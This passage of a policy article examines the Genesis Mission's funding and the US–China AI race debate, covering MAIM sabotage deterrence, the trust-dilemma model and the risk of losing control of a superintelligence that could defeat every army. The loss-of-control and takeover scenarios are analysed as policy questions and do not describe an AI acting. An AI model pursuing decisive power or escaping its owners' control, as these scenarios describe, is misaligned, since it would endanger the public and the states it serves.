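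These are ordinary research grants, mostly small, and university scientists lead most of the projects. The national laboratories provide the computers and the platform, and they dominated the first round. But "led by the national laboratories" is only loosely true of the Genesis Mission and is not true of the data centres.

### How much of the money is new

Very little of the federal money is clearly new, and the order committed none. Some of the $320 million came from a July 2025 budget law, passed four months before the mission was created. That law gave the department $150 million for scientific AI and its nuclear weapons agency $115 million. Other awards in that round came from competitions the department had opened in 2024, so Clare Zhang describes the total as a mix of new and previously planned work.

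The $293 million competition was new, but opening it did not increase the department's budget. The July and October selections together would cost more than $350 million even if every July project except the largest received the minimum first-phase award, so the department must have found more money or expect to draw on later budgets.

The largest figure is the more than $5 billion pledged across some 15 agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge mostly assigns existing science budgets to AI, which may be a good use of them, rather than adding $5 billion to American science funding.

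For 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, Wilkinson reports, and a Senate draft in November capped funding for Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million.

### A comparison of scale

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or about $40 billion today, since consumer prices are roughly 18 times higher than in 1945. The agencies have pledged $5 billion to Genesis, an eighth of that amount, and adding industry's $2.5 billion brings the total to less than a fifth. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. At that rate, they would spend the cost of the Manhattan Project every 20 days and the agencies' $5 billion in two and a half days.

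The comparison makes the companies' effort look larger than it is in some respects. Their figure covers all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, and the four firms duplicate much of one another's work. The American economy is also far larger now. If the wartime project's peak year is scaled up to match, the four companies spend about seven times as much, a smaller gap than the raw totals suggest. But the comparison also understates the government's contribution, because the Genesis sums leave out the laboratories themselves, including their supercomputers, staff and decades of data that no company could buy. Nor can a price index account for differences in what money could buy, since no sum would have bought a modern computer in 1944.

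### Tenant or landlord

The department owns the federal land that the companies want to lease, so Zhang Zhipeng's description of Washington as a tenant, in the South China Morning Post commentary, is wrong about land. It is right about the AI models, which the department uses but neither owns nor controls. The quarrel with Anthropic showed what can happen when a supplier and its government customer disagree about how the models are used.

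Renting also has advantages. A leading model can be out of date within a year, and a government that had paid to build one would be left with an outdated model. The department can also bargain with its data. The order calls the federal scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world, and Gil told Congress that data was "the heart of the equation". If the laboratories train good scientific models on that data, they will depend less on the companies. The $30 million for Argonne is a start, though small by industry standards.

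A related complaint is that the effort is industrial policy labeled as security. The order lists workforce productivity and a better return on taxpayers' investment among its aims, alongside national security. Gil answers that falling behind in science would itself be a security disaster. He told the House committee that AI can speed up some work a thousandfold or more, and that an adversary who adopted it first "won't be 10% better. They'll be 1,000x better". That stretches the evidence, because although a simulation may run a thousand times faster, someone still has to build and test the reactor. His argument is strongest for weapons work and weakest for Portsmouth, where OpenAI will be able to use the computers it rents to serve its ordinary customers.

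### The dispute over research budgets

The administration praised the laboratories while proposing to cut their funding. According to Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, its 2026 budget request would have cut $2.75 billion from them and eliminated more than 7,700 jobs. The renewable energy laboratory in Colorado would have lost more than half its funding and Pacific Northwest more than 30 per cent, though Los Alamos and Livermore would have gained. The request also cut about $45 million from fusion, a longtime interest of Wright's. Wright told Congress that he was "keen actually to grow the budget" for laboratory work on AI, quantum computing and fusion. He thereby partly answered the criticism of the cuts, but also conceded that his own administration had proposed the opposite.

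A proposed cut to the NSF's budget has since become the larger worry. Congress gave the agency about $8.8 billion for 2026, and the White House has asked for $4.0 billion for 2027. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that the $293 million was "a good thing to do" but no substitute for the NSF, which paid for much of the early research behind AI. Navin Girishankar of CSIS told Axios that American leadership in science is hard to reconcile with four decades of declining public spending on research.

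Gil's reply is to ask Congress for higher research spending and a bipartisan law that would keep the Genesis Mission going under later presidents. Concern that other research will suffer remains. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), an interview Gil gave to the American Institute of Physics' news service, covers concerns about the rest of the department's science budget. Across the government, the concern is well founded. Kratsios has said that the $5 billion will come from science agencies, and when total funding is falling, money set aside for AI leaves less for everything else.

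Gil told Wilkinson in November that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". The department was then funded at 2026 levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

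## The case for winning an AI race with China, and its critics

Wright's speeches about the race depend on four claims: that AI will be decisive for defence, the economy and science; that China could take a meaningful lead in it; that the United States could not tolerate coming second; and that winning depends on abundant energy and fewer obstacles to building. He never set out this case step by step, but his policy needs all four claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

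### How decisive AI will be

Wright's best evidence is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. AI companies rely heavily on coding agents to build their next models, and better agents should help build better successors. Even *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which opposes racing, takes this possibility seriously. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A country that had such progress to itself, even briefly, could pull ahead in weapons, medicine and manufacturing at once.

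A technology can transform the world without giving its first owner power over everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that if AI spreads through economies gradually, as the machinery of the Industrial Revolution did, rival states will keep rough military parity by developing and adopting it themselves. The advantage would then go to countries that use AI well. Giving working scientists good models, as the Genesis Mission tries to do, would matter more than reaching any particular milestone first. AI would be decisive as the bomb was only if its abilities jumped so fast that nobody could catch up. Wright hasn't made clear in his speeches whether he expects gradual spread or a sudden jump.

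### China's chances

In December 2026 the strongest AI models available to the public came from American companies. The best Chinese models were some months behind, although they led among models whose weights anyone can download. American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so the real gap may be wider. The gap was already small in 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the countries were "probably only months apart".

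Wright is right that China could get ahead, because one good idea or one theft of model weights could wipe out a lead of a few months. Chinese companies are also investing in AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a pause in AI development, points to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

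It is less clear that the Chinese government is racing for superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in the resulting policies. They also point out that the US government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it thought the country's survival was at stake.

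Alibaba's roadmap suggests that Ó hÉigeartaigh overstates his point, though it is a company's plan, not the government's. Wright's argument also requires only that China could take the lead, because a prudent government prepares for what a rival might do. Evidence about China's intentions matters more when officials decide how much danger to accept for the sake of speed. Rendall and colleagues expect that American talk of a race could push China into one, even if China is not racing now.

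### The German bomb that never came

Early in 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. German physicists continued a small programme, mostly aimed at building a reactor. The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District that August. *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a Common Dreams essay, argues that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the original Manhattan Project gathered momentum. The essay was a response to a social-media post in which the Energy Department called for a "new Manhattan Project".

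This is true, but the Americans could not have known it in 1942. They got firm evidence only in late 1944, when an intelligence mission following the Allied armies found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around the end of that year, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. Common Dreams calls him the only scientist to resign from the project on ethical grounds. Almost everyone else stayed, and the following summer the United States used the bombs on Japan.

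Not knowing how far Germany had got justified starting the Manhattan Project. The work continued after the Allies learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, because by then the project had its own momentum and the bomb could be used against Japan. In his speeches about the race, Wright did not say what evidence about China would persuade him to slow down.

The essay is weaker on what to do instead. Its question about the race, "win what, exactly?", is fair because Wright never defined victory. It calls for a global initiative to demilitarise technology and put it under democratic control, but does not explain how China would come to join. It also says that Americans can no longer "invoke the specter of an existential adversary", but offers no argument to Wright's supporters, who think China may become one.

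### Why coming second might be intolerable

Hendrycks and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, set out the most alarming version of Wright's fear. They expect superintelligence, if it comes, to result from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In their view, a country a few months ahead might start one and be far ahead before anyone could copy it. It could then invent missile defences, drones or cyberweapons good enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, and the rival would survive only as long as the winner allowed. They write that an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

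China's leaders can follow the same reasoning about an American lead. Hendrycks started from this point in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if a rival tried to build superintelligence for itself alone, any great power would sabotage the project before it succeeded, because it would face domination if the rival kept control of the system and disaster if the rival lost control. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

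Under MAIM, states would watch one another's AI projects, by spying if necessary, and make clear what they will not accept, above all an intelligence recursion. If a rival went ahead, they would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks on its data centres and escalate to physical attacks only if those failed. A rival that expected to lose its investment before finishing the project would have a reason not to start and to accept inspections instead. States would be threatening to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would hold for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint more reliably.

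### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

A rival threatening sabotage has to know when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that full automation of AI research is a very late point to intervene, and that companies approach it smoothly. A model trained for ordinary programming will probably be good at AI research too, so an outside government would struggle to tell a dangerous project from a commercial one. States would need inspections to know when to carry out their threat, but the threat is supposed to be how they win the right to inspect.

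MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If the prize is world dominance, a delay may not deter anyone, and the saboteur would have to threaten wider attacks, with a greater risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see the same danger in *Against racing to AGI* if data centres become well protected against hackers, because MAIM would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone.

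Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down its power grid. They think that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They add that MAIM would be useful even against a determined racer, who would have to spend money on protection instead of research. Their answer on timing is reasonable, but the power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice a blackout, while a company could automate its research in secret.

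A rival also has to be willing to act. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that seems harmless, particularly while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

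Oscar Delaney and Wildeford were early sceptics in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In his later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates that if the United States leads, there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would mount attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent.

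These figures are one analyst's guesses, and he admits that they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. But they imply a 42 per cent chance of serious Chinese attacks and about a 17 per cent chance that the United States would refuse to back down after them. Someone who wants to race for superintelligence should find the last figure more worrying than the first is reassuring. MAIM may well fail to keep the peace, but it may still describe how a war could start.

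### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is a terrible idea if its supporters' own assumptions are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

The first danger is war, because if an American superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack before the system was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was coming, the project stayed secret, or China thought it could win. But if China did not understand, it would not be racing. A project that needs enormous data centres is very hard to hide. And if China thought it could win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

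The winner would then have to keep control of a system that could defeat every army in the world, including the winner's own. Faster improvement would give the owner a larger lead but leave less time to learn to control the system. Even a system that obeyed its owners would let the few people in charge of it overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman think winning could therefore end the democracy that many Americans want to protect by winning.

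People often describe arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The table lists the United States' payoff first and China's second, and higher numbers are better. The trust dilemma figures are Katzke and Futerman's. The prisoner's dilemma figures are illustrative and differ only in the payoff for racing alone, which is 12 instead of 2.

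| United States | China | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| Races | Holds back | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, racing raises the United States' payoff from 10 to 12 in the prisoner's dilemma but lowers it from 10 to 2 in the trust dilemma. If China races, the United States should race in both games, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The prisoner's dilemma therefore has one stable outcome, in which both countries race, while the trust dilemma also has a second, in which both hold back.

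In the trust dilemma, each side's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above one in two.

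The conclusion therefore depends on the payoffs, which supporters of a race dispute. Someone who thinks the United States could build superintelligence safely, deter an attack and remain a democracy would rate winning at 12 rather than 2. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing is rational. If American leaders saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if they didn't, they would build it.

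Roussel and colleagues examined this with a model in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both governments think losing control of AI would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear this less, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the country behind races to catch up. If they fear it less still, both race. The temptation to race is strongest when the two countries are almost level, which is close to the situation in late 2026. The researchers concede that the room for a pause looks limited for now, but they expect it to grow as fear of losing control spreads.

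Verification is the other weak point. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres, but AI companies build those for ordinary customers too. MIRI's point about programming models counts against their argument as much as against MAIM. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so an agreement would be easier to verify now than later.

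Much of this criticism arguably doesn't apply to Wright. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general lead in technology, and think the United States can keep its lead without racing to superintelligence. Most of what Wright said is consistent with seeking only a general lead. But he also wanted to help the industry "run fast and hard", and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of the leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. If the government speeds up everything those companies do, it will speed up that work too, unless it makes an exception, which Wright did not propose.

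### Critics who would rather buy time

Some strategists favour preparation over racing or threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, argues that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, however fast AI advances. It proposes making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Much of this would be worth doing even if China turned out to be racing hard, whereas a pause would not.

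Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons like Wright's are misdirecting AI policy. She considers the threats from advanced AI serious and wants to create "space and time" for the government to deal with them. A race would work against that aim because it gives company heads a patriotic reason to release their models sooner, and their power over releases worries her.

### Energy and the neighbours

Wright's argument about energy is much easier to test. AI companies need huge amounts of electricity. The 10 gigawatts planned for the Portsmouth site in Ohio is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds power plants faster. An American company that has bought its chips can still wait years for a connection to the grid. If computing power decides who leads in AI, then permits, power lines and generators matter as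 much as Wright says.

Yet China is still behind despite having so much electricity. Delaney thinks a shortage of computing power could keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. The most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan, whose disputed status makes their supply less secure than that of gas or coal. Energy may well be what limits American companies, but having more of it will not be enough to win the race.

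Heatmap News reports that Wright has also favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power and excludes wind from his "energy dominance" agenda. Data centres run day and night, so there is good reason to want gas and nuclear plants. But if losing to China would be as bad as he says, it is hard to see why he would reject any source that could be ready soon.

Wright's promise of affordable energy has met the most resistance. A new data centre can raise other customers' bills if demand grows before new plants open, or if the utility spreads the cost of plants and lines across all customers. It can also lower their bills if it pays its full share and helps cover the grid's fixed costs. The outcome depends on contracts and regulators, so neither Wright's assurances nor his opponents' fears can be right everywhere.

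At a conference held by Amazon's cloud business in mid-2026, Wright said "there's nothing wrong" with critics of data centres and that he aimed to win their "hearts and minds" (Combs, 2026, *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*). This was a better answer than calling them obstacles to victory, but it did not persuade many voters, and most local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in the November elections. Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

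Those votes were held where opposition was already strong enough to get a measure on the ballot, so they do not show what the whole country thinks. They do show that a national race matters little to people who expect to pay for it. General Groves did not need local voters' support for the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the Army gave some families at Oak Ridge only a few weeks to leave their farms and did not tell them why.
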